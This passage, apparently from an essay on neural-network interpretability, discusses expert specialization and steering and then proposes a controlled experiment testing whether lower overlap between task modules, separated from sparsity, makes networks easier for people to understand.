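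Targeted edits measure how well a network can be controlled, and control is valuable even when understanding is incomplete. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a model whose separate groups of parameters, called experts, specialize in a way that resembles the brain. According to Han and colleagues, who cite the paper, this preserved the model's reasoning performance and made it more interpretable and steerable. This result is more promising than that of Golechha and colleagues, perhaps because AlKhamissi and colleagues imposed particular functions on the experts instead of waiting for arbitrary clusters to acquire them.

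People can steer a model without understanding it. Someone who knows which expert handles social reasoning could switch it off without knowing how it works. Merullo and colleagues' edit is better evidence of understanding because they predicted its effect on other heads as well as on the final answer.

### An experiment that would test the link

A direct test would vary overlap while keeping accuracy and sparsity the same, and then measure how well people understand the networks. To vary overlap, researchers could train networks on ten tasks and minimize

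average task error + μ · (average similarity between tasks)

where the similarity between two tasks is

Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² · Σᵢ bᵢ²)

and aᵢ and bᵢ are neuron i's importance scores for the two tasks, estimated from gradients and with negative scores set to zero. The similarity is 0 if the tasks have no important neurons in common and 1 if their scores are proportional. A positive μ discourages sharing and a negative μ encourages it. Unlike a penalty on the number of shared neurons, this term can't be reduced just by using fewer neurons for everything.

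The experiment would need four groups of networks, combining low or high overlap with many or few remaining weights. Researchers would prune all networks in a group to the same number of weights and continue training them with the overlap term in place. They would then check that the low-overlap and high-overlap groups match in accuracy, number of active neurons, module size and module reliability. Without these checks, researchers could again confuse the effects of overlap and sparsity.

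Participants who do not know which group a network belongs to would then study the module for one task. They would all have the same tools and the same amount of time, perhaps two hours, to look at activations and weights and run ablations. They would then predict the network's answers to unusual inputs and the effects of ablations they had not tried. A second set of participants would see only examples of inputs and outputs, and the measure of understanding would be how much better the first set predicts. A third set would study random sets of neurons of the same size as the module, to test whether the module itself was useful.

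The participants should then study a second task in the same network. If shared parts help in the way Merullo and colleagues' results suggest, the second task should take less time to understand when overlap is high. Testing only one task would miss this advantage and make low overlap look better than it is.

With 30 training runs per group, a comparison of low with high overlap would have 60 networks on each side. Suppose a network's prediction score, averaged over several participants, has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. The experiment would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

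If people understand the low-overlap networks better at both levels of sparsity, that would be good evidence that low overlap makes networks easier to interpret. If they do better only when a network has fewer weights, regardless of overlap, sparsity is the more likely explanation for earlier findings. Low overlap might also help with the first task and hurt with the second. The best design would then depend on whether someone wants to understand one function or the whole network.

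The full study would be expensive, since even with one participant per network, the first task alone would take 240 hours. A pilot could use language models as participants, with people repeating the test on a random selection of networks. The pilot would help in choosing tasks and test questions, but its scores would measure human understanding only if people and language models predict the same networks well.
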